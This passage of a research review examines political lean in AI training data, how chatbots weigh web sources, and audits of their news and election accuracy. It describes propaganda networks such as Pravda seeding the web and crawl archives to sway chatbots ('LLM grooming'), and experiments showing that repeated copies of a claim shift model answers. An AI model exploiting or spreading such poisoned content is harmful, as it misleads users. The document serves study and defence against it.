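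| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The labels cover only slant, so a careful report on global warming and a lazy column on it would probably both count as left-leaning if they argued for cutting emissions. The ratios therefore don't show that the training data is inaccurate, or that one side's documents are better argued. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their data contains, but they don't recommend equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents.

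Labelling errors could push the ratios in either direction. On news articles that people had already labelled, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral. If they missed documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, its true left-to-right ratio would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

Mistakes about neutral pages could have the opposite effect, because about 94% of the sample is neutral. If the models wrongly labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral pages as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, those pages would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning group, and the true ratio would be about 1.3. These errors would have to be nearly twice as common, and all in one direction, to account for the whole difference.

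As a check that relies less on the labelling models, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the documents came from outlets they classed as left-leaning. But 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so these would supply 79% of the documents even if every outlet contributed equally. This suggests that the excess of left-leaning news comes mostly from which outlets are popular, and little from how developers filter the web.

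### Why the correlation can't show cause

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored a dataset by the number of documents that support or oppose the policy:

S = (support − oppose) / (support + oppose)

In the sample from the Pile, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.37. To score the models, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Because models' answers vary with the wording, they asked each question in 72 versions, 30 times each.

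Dataset and model scores had an average correlation of r = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The average covers seven dataset-model pairs, five of which involve versions of Olmo 3. Each correlation uses only eight points, one per issue, so the uncertainty is large. For Falcon2, r is 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, r is 0.66 and the interval includes zero, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

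The eight issues also aren't independent. People who favour a larger welfare state also tend to favour environmental protection and oppose strict limits on migration. All the datasets lean towards the four policies the left usually supports and away from the four the right supports, and so do most of the models. Two sets of scores with that pattern will correlate strongly even if one has no influence on the other.

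The datasets resemble each other so closely that a model would correlate well even with data it never saw. For any three sets of scores A, B and C, the correlations must satisfy:

r(A,C) ≥ r(A,B) × r(B,C) − √[(1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)]

A strong correlation between the stances of a model and those in a dataset can't show that the model got its stances from that dataset. Falcon2's stances correlate with those in its training data, RefinedWeb, at 0.88, and RefinedWeb's correlate with Dolma 3's at 0.956. Given those two figures, Falcon2's correlation with Dolma 3 must be at least 0.70, even though its developers didn't train it on Dolma 3.

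The stance labels may also be biased, because GPT-5.4 mini assigned them and may share some of the lean of the models under study. If it tended to give ambiguous documents the same stance those models take in their answers, the correlation would rise for reasons unrelated to training.

Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish cause. Researchers could test for cause by training copies of a model on data with different political mixtures, much as Waight and colleagues did with scripted news. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on political text slightly shifted a model's political leaning. Those experiments make it plausible that the pretraining mixture matters too, but they can't show how much of a model's usual leaning comes from it.

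### The lean before post-training

The base version of Olmo 3, which had gone through pretraining only, already leaned in the same political direction as the finished model. Critics often attribute chatbots' political lean to post-training, but that can't be the only source, at least in this model. The evidence is thin, because base models follow instructions poorly and often give inconsistent answers. On two of the eight issues, base Olmo 3 had no statistically significant stance.

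Post-training may still strengthen the lean. Olmo 3's post-training data contains less political text than its pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. The example answers had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. Some of this probably comes from examples that teach a model to avoid insulting people, since the most common topics include words such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful". A developer who adds such examples for safety could unintentionally shift the model's politics. Olmo 3 is the only one of the three models with open data from every stage, so it isn't clear how general this is.

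Post-training can also weaken a slant, as it did when Waight and colleagues translated their examples into Chinese, so a developer who wants an even-handed model doesn't need a perfectly balanced training corpus. But the result suggests that post-training in one language may leave a slant in another largely intact, and a company that tests for even-handedness only in English could miss it.

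## How chatbots choose web sources, and what happens where good ones are missing

When a chatbot searches the web, its developer can block a bad site without retraining the model. But the model has to weigh pages of very uneven quality each time someone asks a question, and on some subjects it finds only bad ones.

In January 2025, after Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. According to an article in Lawfare, no such pilot exists. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how Jepp Hansen died.

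### From question to citation

The model first turns the question into one or more search queries. A query that includes the name "Jepp Hansen" will mostly match pages that use the name, and most of those repeat the false story. A broader query about Danish soldiers in Ukraine would be more likely to find a reliable page.

The wording of a question can therefore affect which sources a chatbot finds. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to leading questions, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion, such as that Ukraine and NATO were dragging out the war for profit.

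The query then goes to a search engine, which can return only pages in its index. Claude uses Brave's search engine, Gemini uses Google's, and ChatGPT has used a mix of Bing and Google, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The memo also cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions. Many publishers that keep their work out of training data therefore also keep it out of search-based answers.

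Next, the system ranks the results and passes a few pages or passages to the model. The ranking depends heavily on how closely a page matches the query, and a false article about Jepp Hansen closely matches a question about him. Some sites also design their pages to rank well with AI systems, a practice known as generative engine optimisation.

The model then writes an answer from these passages and from what it learned in training. It might repeat the story, note that only Russian outlets report it, or write that it can't confirm that the man exists. The result depends partly on source discernment, which means giving more weight to claims from more reliable sources.

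Finally, the system attaches links, which don't always support the sentence beside them. In one of FDD's tests, ChatGPT wrote that more than 50% of the Gaza Strip was under some form of Israeli control and linked to pages that gave figures of 70% and 81%. Those pages counted no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but a reader checking the claim would have found figures that measured something else.

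### Whether models give reliable sources more weight

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested the writing step separately from the search. In nearly 670,000 trials across 13 models, they asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular news site had given a certain figure, and asked it to answer again.

The experiment used 132 real news sites, half with high reliability ratings and half with low ones. Each half contained equal numbers of popular, moderately popular and obscure sites. The researchers made the claims by multiplying the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so most of the claims were false. They assigned claims to sites regardless of the sites' ratings.

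One kind of question asked about the number of pupils per teacher in a given country and year. Suppose that the true figure T is 40 and the model's first answer P₁ is 30. The researchers then tell it that a news site gives the figure C as 20, and the model changes its answer to P₂ = 26. They calculate two quantities:

Update: Δ = |P₁ − P₂| = |30 − 26| = 4

Improvement: I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T| = |30 − 40| − |20 − 40| = −10

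The improvement is negative because the site's figure is further from the truth than the model's first answer. Ideally, the model would have kept that answer. If the site had given 40, the improvement would have been +10, and a large update would have been right.

Source discernment is the rank correlation, over many trials, between the size of the update and the reliability of the site. It is 1 if larger updates always go with more reliable sites and 0 if reliability makes no difference. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement. This table gives both for five of the models, along with how often each model kept a correct first answer when it was given a false claim.

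| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

None of the 13 models scored above 0.06 on source discernment. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared trials with the same question and claim, models updated more in response to the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time. Newer and larger models were better at judging claims but no better at judging sources. The researchers suggest that a model can often spot a wrong figure by general reasoning but can judge a news site only if it has learned something about that site.

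A site's popularity and reliability both had little influence (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03), though popularity had about twice as much. More importantly, the name of the site hardly affected the answer.

The truth scores are not as bad as they look. A model that always moved a third of the way towards any claim would update most on the wildest claims, so it would score well below zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of −0.25 fits that pattern. A model that scores near zero must be resisting wild claims to some extent.

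In 22.1% of all trials, a model with a wrong first answer moved further from the truth, and in 21.3% it moved closer. In another 8.2% it abandoned a correct answer. The experiment used a large proportion of false claims, so these shares don't show how often a real web search makes an answer worse.

To find out why source discernment was so low, the researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, which reflects some knowledge of the sites but not much. The models also applied their own ratings inconsistently, as the correlation between a model's rating of a site and the size of the model's update was only 0.46. Asking for a rating raised source discernment to 0.089, and Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions as an easy improvement for chatbots that search the web.

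However, the researchers assigned claims to sites without regard to reliability, so the good sites were wrong as often as the bad ones, and a model that deferred to good sites would not have given more accurate answers. The test therefore measures whether models follow the sensible rule of giving more weight to reliable sources, but not whether ignoring that rule makes them less accurate. In a survey of 299 American users of language models, most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source, and most said they would trust a model less if it didn't.

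All the questions had numerical answers, and the newest model tested, GPT-5, has since had several successors. The researchers also told the models about each claim instead of letting them search. When they repeated the test on two smaller models and presented the claim as a search result, source discernment stayed about the same.

Models used outside information best on the subjects where their first answers were already most accurate. Those answers were far more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. This result suggests that models are worst at using web search where it is most needed to fill gaps in their knowledge.

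### Repeated claims

Models can tell sources apart in simpler situations. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. Each table came from an invented source, and the two disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. The model had to choose between the two answers, and because everything was fictional, it could not draw on facts from its training.

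The researchers measured how much the probability of answer A changed once the model could see the sources:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If naming a government agency above table A and a social media account above table B raised the probability of answer A from 50% to 62%, SP would be 12 points. Across models, government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media accounts. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also had more influence.

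This ranking no longer held when Schuster and colleagues repeated the weaker source's claim. They compared three ways of presenting a claim from social media alongside a conflicting claim from a government agency.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in SP | Claim the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies from the same account | 30 points | Social media |
| Two copies, each from a different account | 34 points | Social media |
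| One copy with two accounts named above it | 6 points | Government |

A second copy from the same account changed the models' answers far more than a second account did, whereas a careful reader would count independent witnesses and ignore copies. A search that returns ten rewrites of one false story may therefore mislead a model even if every site is obscure.

Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 in the comparison between government and social media sources. A search system could also remove exact copies before passing results to the model, though reworded copies are harder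 to detect.

The experiment used tables and forced the models to choose an answer without any reasoning. The results might differ with ordinary news articles or with models that reason before they answer. When the researchers let models reply that the question couldn't be answered, most still chose one of the two claims more than half the time.

Two differences between the studies may explain why Schuster and colleagues found that models were sensitive to sources, while Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost no sensitivity. Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source, which a model can identify from a name such as "Civil Registry". Ashkinaze and colleagues used only news sites, so a model needed information about which of two outlets had the better record. The models in their study also often had an answer already, whereas a model given two claims about an invented person has little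 except the source to go on.

Both results can be true. A model may give a government agency more weight than an anonymous account and still treat a careful newspaper and a careless one alike. For journalism, the failure to tell newspapers apart matters more. Favoring government sources also works only where governments are honest, and Schuster and colleagues warn that institutions can be captured.

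### Good evidence in the search results

A model has less need to judge sources if the search finds a page that settles the question. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim.

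The researchers scored the models by macro F1, an average over the six labels. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the model is correct when it applies a label, and recall is how often it applies the label to claims that deserve it. A perfect model would score 1. Models that relied on their training alone scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the results of OpenAI's models, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages.

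DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles. The best score was 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The improvement was large partly because the summaries came from the articles that had set the correct labels, so a model mainly had to find the right summary and copy its verdict. The experiment shows that models can use good evidence when they have it, but it doesn't show that they can tell good evidence from bad. Like the same-day news test described by Stanford HAI, it suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right page.

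The search-based models cited few bad sources. According to Stanford, almost 99% of the cited sources that NewsGuard had scored were generally credible, although the mix leaned politically left. But the claims PolitiFact checks are mostly well known and widely covered, so obscure subjects are a harder test.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

The false story about Jepp Hansen filled a data void. Russian media invented him, so the first pages to mention him were false.

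*The SMeL Test* simulated this situation. Researchers gave each model one untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction about an invented government agency, along with 15 irrelevant web pages. They told it to ignore untrustworthy sources, then asked a question that only the untrustworthy document answered, such as the size of the agency's budget. Every model repeated the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time.

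Models did much better when a reliable document gave a competing answer. They could also identify the better sources when asked directly, so the main problem was that they didn't apply this ability when answering questions. Models that reason before answering were better at applying it, but larger models did not consistently outperform smaller ones.

The best-known attempt to exploit this possible weakness is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that the network was trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". The ten chatbots in their audit repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

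The audit covered 15 false stories, according to a copy of the full report in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave an inconclusive reply in 18.2%.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted 3.6 million propaganda articles published by the network in 2024. NewsGuard's statement that these articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems" goes well beyond the evidence, because the audit tested chatbots on only 15 stories and could not show that the other articles had affected any answer. The evidence of intent is stronger, since John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading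 their narratives could "change worldwide AI".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They asked each chatbot every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

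Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, but only four used it to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda story as one of a set of "conflicting reports", which could still mislead a reader.

The Pravda citations came almost entirely from prompts about obscure claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompt, so gaps in coverage explain the pattern better.

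That reasoning is only partly convincing. A network that publishes millions of articles on every subject will be most visible on subjects nobody else has written about, whether or not it targets them. Grooming and data voids can therefore be parts of the same explanation, in which the network supplies the text and chatbots use it because they find nothing else. The audit does count against the stronger claim that propaganda has corrupted chatbots' answers about the war in general.

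Both audits were small. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so different questions might have changed the result substantially. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. The last criticism seems inconsistent with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunked stories separately.

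Larger and more recent work supports the reassuring view for ordinary questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe their automated audit, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, and least often when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

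Even recent models do much worse in data voids, which are subjects that mainstream outlets have barely covered. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Claude repeated contested or false claims from sites run by or aligned with the Kremlin in 70% of its answers, and Mistral did so in 71%. "Contested or false" is a broad category, and the researchers picked subjects on which they expected to find problems. Even so, such high rates are hard to explain unless these models have a serious weakness in handling a lack of good sources.

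Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask questions that lead into a data void. Thousands of people may well ask a chatbot about a rumour that has just started to spread, before any newspaper has looked into it. Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would show how common such questions are.

### Citing a source and endorsing it

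Some of the most alarming figures about propaganda in chatbots are counts of links, not of false statements. In late 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and ended every prompt with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers.

That figure depends heavily on a broad definition of "state-aligned". FDD's own experts decided which outlets qualified, and they included Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government mostly funds. The chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time, so the headline figure will be much less striking to a reader who groups it with the BBC. The Russian figures are smaller but harder to dismiss. Pravda sites and the state news agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, though no Pravda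 page appeared in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search.

A chatbot may cite a state outlet to report a government's position or debunk a false story. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, only about one Pravda citation in eight supported a false claim. FDD accepts that chatbots' answers are often more balanced than the pages they link to, but fears that readers who click through to check an answer will find more slanted material. It blames much of the problem on paywalls and newspapers that block AI systems.

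The British think tank Demos examined both the links and how the chatbots used them in their answers. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded the organisation, which poses as a human rights group and has been sanctioned by the EU and the US. One of its claims was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products.

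The researchers tested five models in English, French and German. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of a debate. In 30.9%, it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. It rejected or debunked the claim in 52%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the group's articles as evidence for the story about human meat.

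*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by the study's lead author, describes how the group made its material easy to find. The models cited the material through 437 different links on connected sites, so one source could look like many. If models respond to repetition as they did in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, this tactic should work well. The pages were also full of statistics and confident wording, and 98% of those the researchers checked let AI crawlers take as much text as they wanted.

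These results may overstate the risk to people who use the latest chatbots. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired the tested model, which only developers could use. Mistral said the researchers had tested a raw model without the safeguards of its finished product. The lurid claims could make the results understate the risk, because they should be easy for a model to reject, or overstate it, because few users are likely to ask about them.

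The percentages in these audits differ so much mainly because the researchers chose different questions and counted different things.

| Audit | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims, some obscure | Support for the false claim | 5% |
| Nilsson-Julien (Demos study) | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsement, or treatment as legitimate | 16.6% |
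| Maristany de las Casas | 15 neutral and leading questions on Ukraine | A Russian state source among the citations | 18% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repetition of the story | 33% |
| FDD | About 180 questions on three conflicts | A state-aligned source among the citations | 57% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Repetition of contested or false claims | 70–71% |

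None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user encounters propaganda. Maristany de las Casas, for example, found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, though the same answers cited many other Russian sources. ChatGPT also cited an article from the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, so blocking RT's own address would not have caught it.

### Propaganda in the training archive

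Pravda's articles can also reach models through training. DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by publishing a full list of its pages.

Forty thousand pages are about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, but they could still matter on a subject with few other pages. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them. The training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

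DFRLab got a clearer result with an older article, a false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine that RT published in January 2023. Common Crawl saved the article at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave Llama the opening, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Like the completed phrases in the study by Waight and colleagues, this is evidence about the training data, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a question about Ukraine.

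Chance and technical details also affect what gets into training data. Common Crawl saved many pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, a programming language that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. Press releases on the same network load without JavaScript, and Llama could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost exactly.

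Pravda content can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors cited Pravda sites, which can bring in material from sanctioned outlets such as RT. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and chatbots in FDD's study cited it more often than any other source. A bad reference there could therefore affect both a model's training and its searches, even if the developer has blocked the Pravda sites.

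### What a published fact-check changes

If missing coverage causes much of the problem, new coverage should help. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports an audit of four leading models on 63 fabricated claims from eight known influence operations. The models rejected the claim in 81% of 2,268 answers and repeated it in 3%. In the other 16%, a user could not tell from the answer whether the claim was true.

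The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. Further analysis suggested that the models had learned from the fact-checks during training, because they used wording from corrections published before their training data ended. Fact-checks could therefore help even a chatbot that doesn't search the web reject fabrications.

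The researchers conclude that a single fact-check can turn a vague answer into a firm rejection. Their comparison makes this plausible but can't establish it, because fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. They tend to pick claims that are already spreading, which also attract news reports and official denials that a model could have learned from instead. The percentages also imply that only about three in ten of the fabrications had a fact-check, so the comparison depends on around 18 fact-checked claims. A stronger test would pair unchecked fabrications, publish a fact-check of one from each pair, and compare the answers of models trained afterwards.

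The test would be quicker with chatbots that search the web, because a new page can affect their answers within days. It would also show how much the choice of publisher matters. Since models give little weight to a news site's reliability, a correction on an obscure blog, or even a false "fact-check" on a propaganda site, might affect answers as much as a correction from a respected fact-checker.

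## How accurate answers about news and disputed facts are

The quality of the pages a chatbot cites doesn't by itself show whether its answer is correct, so researchers also audit the answers by putting a fixed set of questions to finished products and grading the replies. Since 2024 they have reported failure rates from 0% to 90% for questions about news and elections. Much of that range comes from which questions the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure, though some chatbots are also better than others and most have changed over that time.

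### The main audits

NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about ten false claims in the news. Some prompts are neutral and others assume that the claim is true (TechBriefly, 2025). The chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025 (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). The rate was more than 28% in January 2026 (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). NewsGuard tested the chatbots again in May, but the public summary doesn't include a failure rate.

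The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) built on earlier BBC work. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 AI answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact.

The same-day news test that supplied the seafarer example used automatic scoring instead. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports published over 14 days. Forum AI, an AI evaluation company, describes a broader audit in *Introducing NewsBench*. It adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, then used them to grade 12,542 answers.

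Three audits concern the 2026 US midterm elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports tests of six models on voting rules and election controversies. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents results from an analysis, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, of 151,872 answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports the only test here that also graded ordinary search results.

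| Audit | Date | Products | Questions | Grader | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | August 2024, August 2025, January 2026 | 10 chatbots, later 11 | 10 false claims in each round | NewsGuard staff | Repeating the claim | 18%, 35%, over 28% |
| EBU | October 2025 | 4 chatbots | News and current affairs | Journalists | Any significant issue | 45% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Common voter questions, mostly on 3 states | Researchers | Any false factual claim | 0% |
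| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 6 chatbots | 2,100 multiple-choice questions on same-day news | Automatic scoring | Wrong option | 12% on average |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | 4 chatbots | 3,136 prompts on news topics | AI judges | Factual error, bias or poor source | 90% on elections |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 6 models | 15 voting questions for each of 10 states | Analysts, with help from a language model | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer | 29% in English |
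| NPR | July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 30 questions on state-backed falsehoods | Journalists, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | No challenge to the falsehood | 7% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | 7 products | Voting logistics | A consultancy | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |

### Refusals and the rise in NewsGuard's figures

An apparent doubling in a year, from 18% to 35%, suggests that chatbots became much worse at handling false claims. But in August 2024 they gave no answer to 31% of NewsGuard's prompts, and a chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood. By August 2025 they answered every prompt. The 2024 rate among prompts they did answer is:

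18 / (100 − 31) = 26%

On that basis the rate rose from 26% to 35%, an increase of about a third.

| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating the claim | 51% | 65% |

The last row, which is what remains after subtracting the other two, improved. If a refusal counts as a failure, total failures fell from 49% to 35%. Two months before the anniversary report, NewsGuard's own *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reported how often chatbots repeated a false claim or declined to answer. Both measures are valid, but a refusal and a falsehood do different harm, because people who get no answer can look elsewhere and a false answer may keep them from doing so.

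The older chatbots' failure rate might have been higher than 26% if they had answered every prompt, because they may have tended to decline the ones they would have got wrong. It would have reached 35% if they had repeated the claim on 55% of the prompts they declined. In that case, the chatbots of 2025 would have been more willing to answer but no worse at telling true from false.

Chance also affects these scores because each chatbot gives so few answers. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers and Gemini in 16.67%, according to The Decoder, while Desmarais (2025) gives 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's Pi. These percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, covering only ten claims, so one answer changes a score by more than three points. Perplexity had rejected every false claim a year earlier, but NewsGuard has to use new claims in each round,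 so a chatbot's score could worsen just because the claims are harder.

NewsGuard blames the rise on web search, which led chatbots to answer more questions by drawing on a web full of unreliable pages. This is plausible and fits the evidence on data voids, but the audit didn't compare chatbots with and without search. Suzgun and colleagues made that comparison for ordinary North American news and found that search raised accuracy by 31 to 46 points. Search may well improve accuracy on events that many newspapers cover and reduce it on rumours that none have covered.

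### What counts as a failure

Forum AI's 90% is the share of election answers that contained a factual error, were biased or relied on a poor source. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. At least 54% of the election answers therefore failed for bias or poor sourcing, without the judges finding a factual error.

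Across all subjects, about 30% of the answers Forum AI tested contained an error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality, and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Together, these faults could affect at most about 70% of answers, so either election answers must have done much worse than average or the test of sources must have covered more than state media. More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank. Asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearm retailer, which is a poor choice of source but doesn't make their answers false.

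Some errors are trivial, such as a share price that is off by a few dollars, but others could change what a reader thinks about a policy. For example, Gemini put the rise in Arkansas premiums under the Affordable Care Act at 65–67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* found errors in 44% of answers to breaking-news prompts, compared with 26% for "evergreen" ones.

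Good citations are not a reliable sign that an answer is free of these mistakes. Claude had the best average score for source quality in Forum AI's audit, yet 41% of its answers contained an error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's warning that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Suzgun and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

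The EBU's 45% also combines different faults. Only a fifth of the answers had major accuracy issues, while 31% had sourcing problems. ASIS International reports that the rate of sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini and under 25% for each of the other three chatbots. If each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

Multiple-choice questions can instead raise a score, because a list of options makes a question easier. In the February test, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. To measure the effect, Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions in April 2026 both with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three AI graders marked the answers. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for the older GPT-4o mini. Chatbots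 therefore got nearly 30% of the questions wrong without options, even though the BBC is widely indexed and each question had a clear answer.

Identifying particular news articles is harder still. Columbia Journalism Review reports a test in which eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of such queries. Grok 3 failed 94% of them. Its successor, Grok 4, came within a point of the top score in the BBC test. The newer model accounts for some of that difference, but picking a fact from five options, as in the BBC test, is also much easier than tracing an article to its publisher.

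### Rules for voting

Questions about how to vote have official answers, which leaves graders less room for judgement. Even here the results range from 0% to 29%.

The 0% comes from States United, which counted only false statements. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about governors' races, but these omissions did not count as errors. In the autumn 2025 round, the error rates were 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. Changes to the test may explain part of the improvement, since the second round covered three states instead of six and included more types of question. From early February, Google also replaced many of its written election summaries with lists of links, which are unlikely to contain factual errors.

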